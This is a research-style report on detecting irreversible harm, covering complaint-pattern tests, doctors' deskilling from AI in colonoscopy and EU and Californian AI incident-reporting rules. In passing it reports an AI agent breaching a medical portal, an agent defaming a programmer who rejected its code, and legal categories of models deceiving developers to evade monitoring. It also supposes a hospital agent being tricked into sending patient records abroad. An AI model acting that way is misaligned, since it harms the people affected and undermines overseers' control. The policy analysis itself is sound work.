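An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the rules would have passed most of the Dutch decisions, because the rules themselves were the problem. The audit also needs a measure of proportionality, such as the amount reclaimed divided by the amount in error. A ratio of 50 would have stood out in 2013, regardless of how the courts ruled.

Appeals provide evidence at no extra cost, but the number of successful appeals can mislead. Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions about each of two groups. In the first, 100 people appeal and 30 win. In the second, 20 appeal and 8 win. The first group has more successful appeals, but the second wins more often (40% against 30%), which may mean that many people in that group with good cases never appealed. Success rates can also miss settlements. The Dutch recovery operation upheld, at least in part, 37% of the objections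 it ruled on, but almost half of all completed objections ended without a ruling. Before October 2019, success rates would have been misleadingly low anyway, because the highest court backed the benefits office.

Following up the people affected does not depend on anyone's view of the law. The office could have phoned a few hundred families six months after stopping their benefit and asked about rent arrears, debts and children. Because it checked some claims at random, it could also have compared what later happened to those families with what happened to similar families it had not checked, as in an experiment.

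### Finding a pattern in complaints

An office that settles complaints one at a time can treat each complainant fairly and still miss a pattern across the complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts complaint systems that focus on resolving individual incidents with VAERS, the US database of vaccine side effects, which is used to look for patterns across reports.

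Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for such patterns. It compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who uses the system. An analyst first chooses β, the degree of over-representation that would be worrying. In one version of the test, the evidence against the system starts at 1 and changes with every complaint:

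new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (x − βμ))

Here μ is the group's share of all users, and x is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 otherwise. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each complaint counts. The test raises an alarm when the evidence reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted risk of a false alarm.

For example, suppose a benefits office tracks 20 groups and accepts a 10% risk, so the alarm level is 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200. One group makes up 10% of claimants, and β is 2. With λ fixed at 1 for simplicity, each complaint from the group multiplies the evidence by 1.8, and each other complaint multiplies it by 0.8. If half of all complaints come from the group, the alarm sounds after about 30 complaints. If a fifth come from the group, which is twice its share of claimants, the evidence shrinks because every five complaints multiply it by 1.8 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.74.

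Dai and colleagues applied the test to real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the version and β, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021. The researchers think the test might have identified the problem with less data than the original studies used. However, it examined only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so someone had to suspect the condition first.

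Grouping complaints by childcare provider might have been more useful in the Dutch case, since the fraud team targeted whole organisations. If one of 5,000 providers had 0.1% of the parents but 5% of the complaints, then with β at 2 and the same 10% risk, the alarm would sound at about the 17th complaint from that provider. The ombudsman's 2017 report covered about 230 families.

### Silent victims and false alarms

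A group's share of complaints depends on how readily its members complain as well as on how much harm they suffer:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but is half as likely to report it, its reporting rate equals the average (2 × 0.5 = 1), and the test detects nothing. This would have been a serious problem in the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that many victims can't get through the compensation process alone, often because of low literacy, language barriers, poor digital skills or mental illness. The same people would have struggled to complain. Contacting people directly works better. When Dutch municipalities approached young people with payment arrears whom they did not yet know, they reached 56% on average.

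The test also compares groups with one another, so it would not have detected the harm if the all-or-nothing rule had harmed every group equally. To detect such harm, the office would have needed a tolerance for the total number of ruinous demands, like the one Gomez and colleagues propose for chatbots.

The opposite error occurs when the people who complain most are not those who suffer most. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints about refused mortgages, including a case in which applicants with the weakest finances complained most. A fast version of the test, with β set to 1.6, raised its first alarm after an average of 271 complaints, but the group it flagged faced only 1.05 times the average risk of an unjustified refusal. The version in the worked example took 1,688 complaints and flagged a group with 1.71 times the average risk.

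The compensation scheme made errors in both directions. Its quick first check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted as victims. If NRC's sources are right, the state also paid at least €600 million to 20,000 parents who were not victims. According to Hart van Nederland, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about these payments, and the payments slowed help for the real victims.

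A false alarm does much less harm when it leads only to an investigation. If the benefits office had tallied whom its model selected in 2013 and found nothing wrong, it would have lost a few days of an analyst's time.

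## Doctors and other workers who lose skills by relying on AI

People who lose a skill because AI does part of their work may not notice the loss, unlike the Dutch parents, who knew that something had gone wrong years before the state recognised it. A doctor who has become worse at spotting tumours without AI can keep getting good results until the AI fails. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy.

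### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

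Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648, so they may have missed about 39 patients whose adenomas they would have found a few months earlier.

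A missed adenoma is a latent harm, because it usually takes years to become cancer and a later examination may still find it in time. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which suggests that the missed growths were mostly small.

AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The patients in the two periods also differed somewhat, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

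Chance may also have played a part. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors, but the men's change was too small to distinguish from random variation. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They conclude only that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, and they call for trials in which doctors work with and without AI in random order.

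### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because such polyps can be recorded without a laboratory test and so more quickly than adenomas.

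| Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection before AI | Detection without AI afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced | On some days, while using AI on others | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | After losing access to AI | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | After losing access to AI | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a slight improvement to a fall of about five points, so a moderate loss is still possible. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

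Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. If doctors pay less attention because they are used to having help, the effect may fade once the help is gone for good. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI, but less so for one whose AI occasionally breaks down, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would go without AI only some of the time.

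*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. It compared 2,356 patients from each kind of room and found that detection without AI did not decline over time. But doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* argued that the patients probably differed in some way the study had not measured, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and doctors hardly need AI to see cancers that large.

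The dispute raises a problem for all of these studies, because doctors can increase their detection rate by finding more tiny growths without preventing more cancers. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths.

### Randomised experiments in other work

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of causation, but they cover much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for those who never had AI.

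The comparison was flawed because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, used a test without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group scoring 71% and the group without AI scoring 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or explanations scored 76%, about the same as the group without AI. This last comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose how to use the AI.

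Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions, so it is more likely that the AI users had practised less and were less willing to make an effort. They had little reason to try harder, because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

Software engineers showed a similar gap in learning, though those who used AI missed a chance to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%.

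AI can also help people learn. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students, and varied whether they had AI in training, in practice or in both. Having AI in either one alone improved diagnosis, and students who had it in both did best. The effect on skill therefore seems to depend on whether people use AI to learn a task or to avoid doing it.

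### Why a resilience curve misses the loss

A hospital's resilience curve normally shows the results its doctors achieve with the tools they have. While an AI tool is working, the curve can rise even as the doctors' own skill declines. In the following invented example, a department starts using AI in year 1.

| Year | Detection with AI | Detection without AI | Without AI, relative to previous year | Without AI, relative to year 0 |
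| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 30% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 37% | 26% | 93% | 87% |
| 3 | 38% | 24% | 92% | 80% |
| 4 | 39% | 22% | 92% | 73% |

If the AI fails for a day in year 4, detection falls from 39% to 22% and returns to 39% the next morning. The curve shows a full recovery from a one-day outage, but not that the same doctors would have had a 30% detection rate without the AI four years earlier.

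Testing the doctors without AI once a year would reveal the loss only if their results were compared with a fixed baseline. If the department instead requires them to stay above 90% of the previous year's result, they pass every time while losing more than a quarter of their original detection rate. The AI also appears to become more valuable, because the gap between detection with and without it grows from 8 points to 17, but two thirds of that growth comes from the doctors getting worse.

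The Polish figures may be a real case of a shifting baseline. In the months after the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, so AI seemed to add 2.9 percentage points. Yet the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than their rate of 28.4% before the centres had AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group were also using AI on other patients.

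*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar experience with older, non-AI software among accountants at a Finnish IT services company. For over a decade, the software had calculated how the company's equipment lost value and filled in the tax forms. "I did not really need to think about such things," one accountant said. In 2015 the company replaced it with a more general system. Months later, the accountants noticed that the balance sheet didn't add up. Nobody had been making an adjustment that the old software used to make, because the accountants didn't know it was necessary.

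The accountants had been unable to tell the company which features the new system needed. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later study by the same group, found that both workers and managers may be unaware that skills have been lost. Asking staff whether they could cope without a system is therefore much less reliable than having them work without it.

### A stress test for people who use AI

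In November 2026, Shaoshan Liu, a researcher in Shenzhen, proposed a standard way to run such a test. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, applies the resilience curve to a person whose AI suddenly gets worse. The first step is to divide the person's performance at each moment, q(t), by their performance before the change, q₀:

p(t) = q(t) ÷ q₀

A p(t) of 1 means no loss. The deepest drop is 1 minus the lowest p(t). The accumulated loss is the average shortfall below 1 over the test, and subtracting it from 1 gives an overall score. A person has recovered when p(t) returns to at least 0.9 and stays there.

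Liu tried these measures on existing data from 100 people who each chose 30 chess moves, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th move.

| Moves | Good final choices | Relative to baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11–20 (baseline) | 69.6% | 1.00 |
| 21–25 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| 26–30 | 32.8% | 0.47 |

The deepest drop is therefore 0.70, and the average shortfall is about 0.615, which gives an overall score of 0.385. If the baseline is the first 20 moves instead of moves 11 to 20, the score rises to 0.443 for the same play. The group played worse in the early moves, so including them lowers the baseline.

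Ten moves after the change are enough to show that bad advice did immediate damage. The group that experienced the opposite change makes it unlikely that tiredness or harder positions caused it. The ten moves also show some adaptation, because the average rose by 12 points (interval 5 to 19) from the first five moves to the second five.

They are much weaker evidence of whether any particular person recovered. Of the 48 people whose baseline was high enough to analyse, four (8.3%) reached 90% of that baseline in the last five moves. For someone with a baseline of 70%, reaching that threshold takes at least four good choices out of five. A person who had fully recovered would miss it 47% of the time, while a person who still made good choices only a third of the time would reach it about 4% of the time. At that 4% rate, luck alone could account for about two of the four.

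Some players may have been unable to recover however long the test lasted. The baseline included the benefit of good advice, but a player who learns to ignore a bad AI can only return to their unassisted level. If that level is below 90% of the baseline, the player will count as never having recovered, even though they responded perfectly.

The chess data also can't show skill loss. The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get noticeably worse when the AI did. They still had their skill but let bad advice override it. Trained professionals do this too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI worked on invented cases. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT reasoned significantly worse. Measuring lost skill would require removing the AI completely and comparing how people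 perform with how they performed before they ever used it.

A high score isn't always good either. Liu also analysed a study in which people judged art, and found that those who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. Someone who ignores AI altogether would pass the stress test easily, so Liu recommends also reporting how people perform with good advice.

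### Relearning and the loss of teachers

The Finnish accountants recovered much of what they had lost. They studied the regulations, worked out the old software's logic from its past reports, wrote manuals together and took courses. For the hardest cases, they paid the company that had made the software. Their recovery depended on saved records and on other people who still had the knowledge.

One accountant was relearning a skill that another, who started the work after the software arrived, had never learned. In an article summarised in 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that never learning a skill is the greater danger in medicine, because a doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a diagnosis may regain the ability, but one who never learned may not. The physician Rachael Bedard expresses a similar worry in The Straits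 Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). Both arguments are based on experience, and He and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt that training with AI always has this effect.

If newcomers stop learning a skill, a profession can lose it permanently as its older members retire. Suppose a country has 300 specialists who can work without AI, ten of them retire each year, and all newcomers depend on AI. Each specialist could teach two others over three years. After 15 years, the remaining 150 could still train 300 more in three years. After 29 years, only ten would be left. Even if they all postponed retirement and their students started teaching as soon as they were trained, it would take nine years to bring the total to 270. After 30 years, no one would be left to teach the skill. Patients would not notice the loss during those 30 years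 as long as the AI worked.

Books, recordings, foreign specialists or AI tutors might make up for some of the missing teachers, though more easily in teaching people to read a scan than to handle an instrument. Relying on a few experts is also risky long before the last one retires. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) warn that a team can look well coordinated while every difficult case ends up with the same specialist. They recommend occasionally doing tasks without AI and rehearsing for times when it is unavailable. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle some cases without AI, much as US aviation authorities encourage pilots to fly manually occasionally.

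### Skills worth abandoning

Some skills are not worth maintaining. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. He describes in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) how the newer methods improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen also considers it necessary to let obsolete skills go, but sees a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand and can't respond if the automation fails.

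*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of a medical journal article, raises the possibility that supervision by doctors sometimes makes AI less accurate. If so, a hospital that pays to preserve its doctors' skills so they can check the AI would be funding a safeguard that sometimes does harm.

Whether a loss is harmless depends partly on how often people have to work without the AI. Suppose AI raises detection by 6 points when it works, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when it doesn't. If the AI is unavailable 1% of the time, the average change is

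0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 6 = 5.88 points

Patients are clearly better off on average, and a hospital could reduce the remaining loss by postponing routine colonoscopies until the AI is working again. The same average would be misleading for emergency surgery, where patients can't wait and may die. It also doesn't cover an AI that keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nobody then knows that the doctors' own skill is needed.

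Chehade's example passes a stricter test, because doctors could use the new methods to treat the complications those methods caused. Equivalent evidence for AI would show that a backup system or another team can take over in time, and that AI alone makes serious errors no more often than AI with a skilled doctor checking it. If skilled doctors catch dangerous errors that less skilled ones miss, their skill is still a safeguard.

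By this standard, colonoscopy does not yet look like a case where AI can harmlessly replace a doctor's skill. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to inspect the intestine thoroughly. A doctor who becomes less careful could miss growths even with AI, which may be why the Polish detection rate with AI was no higher than the rate before doctors had it.

A hospital could check whether its doctors have lost skill by switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, and comparing the results with a fixed baseline from before it had AI. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period. A hospital that does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off one day in 20 would need more than three years to collect them. For a single doctor who does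 500 a year, it would take about 33 years. To check individual doctors, the hospital would have to test them on recorded examinations in which it already knows where the growths are, though this would not show how well they handle the camera.

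## Incident-reporting rules in Europe and California

The European Union and California have two of the most developed sets of rules for AI, but irreversibility plays a small part in both. Reporting laws determine which harms reach a regulator, and a regulator can calculate detection delays or death tolls only from the cases it receives. A doctor who gradually becomes worse at finding growths without AI, for example, will not appear in any official record of AI incidents, because there is no single event that a hospital would have to report.

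### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities.

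The word "irreversible" applies only to infrastructure, where it narrows the definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that a disruption can be irreversible if it requires rebuilding, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, contaminates water, soil or air, or destroys essential records that nobody can reliably restore. It also mentions a rail junction or power substation that would take years to replace. These examples include damage that is slow or impractical to repair, as well as permanent damage. If an AI system destroyed a transformer that took a year to replace, the disruption would probably qualify. A week-long blackout that ended when engineers restarted the grid would not qualify, however many people it affected, unless it also caused a death or one of the other listed harms.

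Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. They have 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if the incident irreversibly disrupted infrastructure or breached people's rights across several countries. Under the draft, they should send an initial report even if they don't yet know whether a disruption is irreversible. This is sensible because waiting to find out could use up most of the time other operators have to protect themselves.

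None of these deadlines shortens the detection delay, because they all start when the provider becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI had recorded its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August 2026. A 15-day deadline would have brought disclosure forward by two weeks, from 10 September to 27 August, but would not have affected the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

In the fundamental rights category, the European Commission wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The Dutch benefits scandal as a whole would meet that test, but a single family's letter would not, so somebody would have had to notice the pattern before a report was required. If an AI system is itself a medical device, as many diagnostic tools are, its provider has to report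 only rights breaches under the AI Act. Medical device law covers other harms.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. The EU has since amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Until then, the reporting duty in Article 73 will apply to few systems.

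Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, requires providers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not cover future incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November 2026.

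### Critical safety incidents under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
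- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

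For stolen weights or loss of control, one injury is enough. The 50-person threshold does not apply to these cases, though secondary accounts often confuse the two thresholds. The law also defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for the reporting duty and once, more broadly, for whistleblower protection. The list above uses the reporting definition.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California SB 53 |
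| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Developer of the frontier model |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Faster deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 for irreversible infrastructure disruption or widespread rights breaches | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Role of irreversibility | Required for infrastructure only | Not mentioned |
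| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | Yes, except for deception |

The 24-hour report goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police. The Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised totals once a year, so outside researchers will not be able to calculate how long any particular incident took to detect or repair.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria, applied in order, for deciding when an AI incident needs a response from several countries. The stress test that found psychological harm from chatbots to be a standing condition comes from this paper, and it covered reporting rules in general.

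The first two cover whether AI was a cause and whether the system is in scope. Under the third, an incident goes straight to an international response if a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or if a developer can no longer stop its system. Under the fourth, the assessor checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern and, if it does, adds up the harm from all related incidents. Under the fifth, the assessor rates the harm on a five-level scale, and level 4 or 5 leads to escalation. The sixth and seventh cover harm spreading across borders and permanent harm in one country with consequences in others. The eighth covers near misses, which lead to an alert to other developers and governments but not to a joint response.

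| Incident | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalated |
| Grok's sexualised images on X | Escalated |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalated |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalated |
| Pro-Kremlin disinformation planted online for AI models to learn from | Escalated |
| An AI agent platform exposes about 35,000 emails and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
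| An AI agent publicly defames a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with unknown AI involvement | Discarded |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discarded |
| OpenAI does not alert the police to a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | Discarded |

Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would work. Even in a random sample, five escalations out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Gomez and colleagues instead chose the cases to cover difficult types, and the two Russian cases overlap. The same team wrote the criteria, applied them and judged the results, with no independent list of correct answers.

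Some of the results also depend on judgements the paper makes inconsistently. It lists no excluded fields under the second criterion, yet it rejects the military case as out of scope. It also gives conflicting reasons for escalating the case of Grok's images. In one passage, the reason is their combined severity. In another, neither the images nor the chatbot harm reached level 4 in any category, and both were escalated only because they crossed borders. The walkthrough is therefore better evidence of where such rules are hard to apply than of whether these eight criteria are the right ones.

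### How reporting rules miss incidents

A developer may detect a danger without ever learning of the harm it causes. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can detect the theft, but it probably won't learn of a death that the copied model causes abroad a year later. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only once somebody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) suggests working through each type of incident in advance to establish who can observe what at each stage.

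The Canadian shooting shows the danger of a high threshold. OpenAI had closed the person's account for violent activity but did not tell the police, because it didn't consider the risk credible and imminent under its internal rules. It is hard to say what the right threshold would have been, since many people write violent things to chatbots and never hurt anyone. The eight criteria would not have helped, and discarding the case is defensible, because the local police were the ones who needed the warning.

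Rules that assess incidents one at a time miss harms that are serious only in combination. Neither the AI Act's definition nor SB 53 has a way to add up smaller incidents, but DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, does. A firm must report a computer failure as major if it affects a critical service and crosses certain thresholds. These include more than 100,000 clients or 10% of all clients affected, a duration of over 24 hours, an effect in at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than €100,000. Each month, the firm must also check whether smaller incidents from the past six months had the same apparent cause and would together cross the thresholds.

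Suppose a bank's AI fraud detector wrongly freezes the accounts of a different group of 40,000 clients in January, March and May, at a cost of €40,000 each time. No single incident crosses the thresholds for clients or cost, but the bank has to report them because together they affect 120,000 people and cost €120,000. Gomez and colleagues propose combining incidents over about 30 days for failures with a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses of different systems, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. With a 30-day limit, nobody would combine the bank's three incidents.

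DORA measures an incident's duration and reach well, but not whether the harm is permanent. A client who only has to wait two days for an account to reopen counts the same as one who misses the deadline for buying a house because of the freeze. Firms must also set and test targets for recovery time and recovery point, but these measure the firm's recovery, not the client's.

Some legal thresholds are also hard to test. A developer that finds a fault has two or 15 days to decide whether the fault has caused an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". It would need to know which obligations apply, what breaches them and how a breach would show up in its own data. Numerical thresholds are easier to use, but they are better suited to harm that can be counted. The severity scale in the stress test has figures for tangible harm but not for distress or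 dependence. Gomez and colleagues call it "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. Such harm is also often ongoing, so they propose a tolerance for it instead of a rule designed for separate events.

### Four layers of reversibility

Where the two laws mention irreversibility at all, they treat it as a yes-or-no question. Gomez and colleagues would instead estimate D, the share of the change from the earlier state that nobody can undo, on a scale from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). They estimate D separately for containment, control, the technical state and society.

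Suppose an outsider tricks a hospital's AI agent into sending 50,000 patients' records to a server abroad. The agent deletes nothing, and staff notice within an hour and shut it down.

| Layer | Situation after the theft | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment: can anyone stop the process? | The copying has stopped | 0 |
| Control: can anyone direct the system again? | The hospital controls its agent but not the stolen copies | 0 or 1 |
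| Technical state: can anyone restore it? | The hospital's records and software are intact | 0 |
| Society: can anyone restore the wider situation? | Patients can't make their diagnoses secret again | Up to 1 |

The control layer has two possible values, depending on what counts as the system. This matters because Gomez and colleagues set D to 1 for every later layer if control is lost for good. The technical damage is zero if the system is the agent, but total if the system includes the stolen copies, even though the hospital's database works perfectly. Individual patients don't have their own layer, so the closest fit for their loss of privacy is the last layer, which mainly covers institutions, markets and public trust.

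On the first day, the hospital doesn't know whether the thieves have opened or sold the files. Gomez and colleagues would use the worst plausible value, 1, and lower it later if, for example, the police seized the server and found that nobody had copied anything. This follows from Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about option value. Treating the theft as serious for a week takes some staff time, but patients could lose the chance to protect themselves if the hospital treats it as minor for that week.

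Gomez and colleagues also give a formula for the overall damage, though they don't intend it for the first decision:

damage = (cost per person × number of people × D) + cost of reaching a new stable state

With invented costs of €1,000 per patient and €2 million for new security, the damage is €52 million if D is 1 and €7 million if D is 0.1. But a D of 0.1 could mean either that every patient permanently lost a little privacy or that 5,000 patients lost all of theirs and the rest lost none.

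The AI Act would probably give a provider longer to report the theft than a deletion. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include the loss or corruption of patient data that nobody can restore. So if the agent had seriously disrupted the hospital by erasing records that had no backup, a provider covered by Article 73 would have two days to report. Stolen records are still in the hospital's database, so the provider might have to report the theft only as a large-scale breach of the right to privacy, within 15 days. Yet the deletion might be easier to recover from, since doctors can repeat many tests. EU data protection law partly makes up for the AI Act's longer deadline by requiring organisations to report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. Under SB 53, the theft would normally not be reportable unless somebody was hurt.

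### Duseja's proposal to route harms to prevention

Duseja would use irreversibility to decide which kind of law applies. If someone can restore what an AI product damaged, ordinary investigation, correction and penalties would be enough. If the harm is irreversible but local, the company would be strictly liable, so it would pay even if it wasn't careless. If the harm is irreversible and systemic, the law would require safeguards in the design before release. Economic policy, such as retraining programmes, would deal with job losses from automation that works as intended.

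A harm counts as systemic if it is irreversible, damages trust or standing across many settings, and spreads faster than anyone can correct it. Required safeguards would include human oversight that leaves a record, limits on how uncertain a system may be before a person takes over, deliberate friction in the user interface, and labels that show where content came from. For Grok's images, the friction could have been a delay before publication or a check that the person in the photo had consented.

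Irreversibility is a matter of degree, so a legal threshold would treat nearly identical cases differently. If the law imposed preventive duties above a D of 0.5, a system whose likely harm scored 0.51 would have them and one at 0.49 would not, though nobody can estimate D that precisely. This problem doesn't seem fatal, because speed limits and age limits share it, and the law could increase the duties in steps so that a small error in D had small consequences. A more serious problem is that D leaves out severity, so a trivial but permanent harm could score 1 and a grave but curable one close to 0. Irreversibility can reasonably strengthen the duties for a severe harm, but it is a poor basis for them by itself.

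A regulator has to impose preventive duties before harm occurs, when it can't yet measure how irreversible the harm will be. It would therefore have to classify types of product by the harm they could plausibly cause. Strict liability for local harm avoids this problem, but it compensates people only after the loss.

### Would early triggers flood regulators?

The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI policy, describes the choice between precautionary and purely reactive incident management as contested. Reports of danger before harm has occurred will include many false alarms, and how much work these create depends mostly on how narrow the reporting trigger is.

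Suppose developers notice 10,000 worrying events a year, of which 20 would lead to severe harm if nobody acted. A fairly narrow trigger catches 18 of the 20 but also picks up 5% of the rest:

18 + 0.05 × 9,980 ≈ 517 reports

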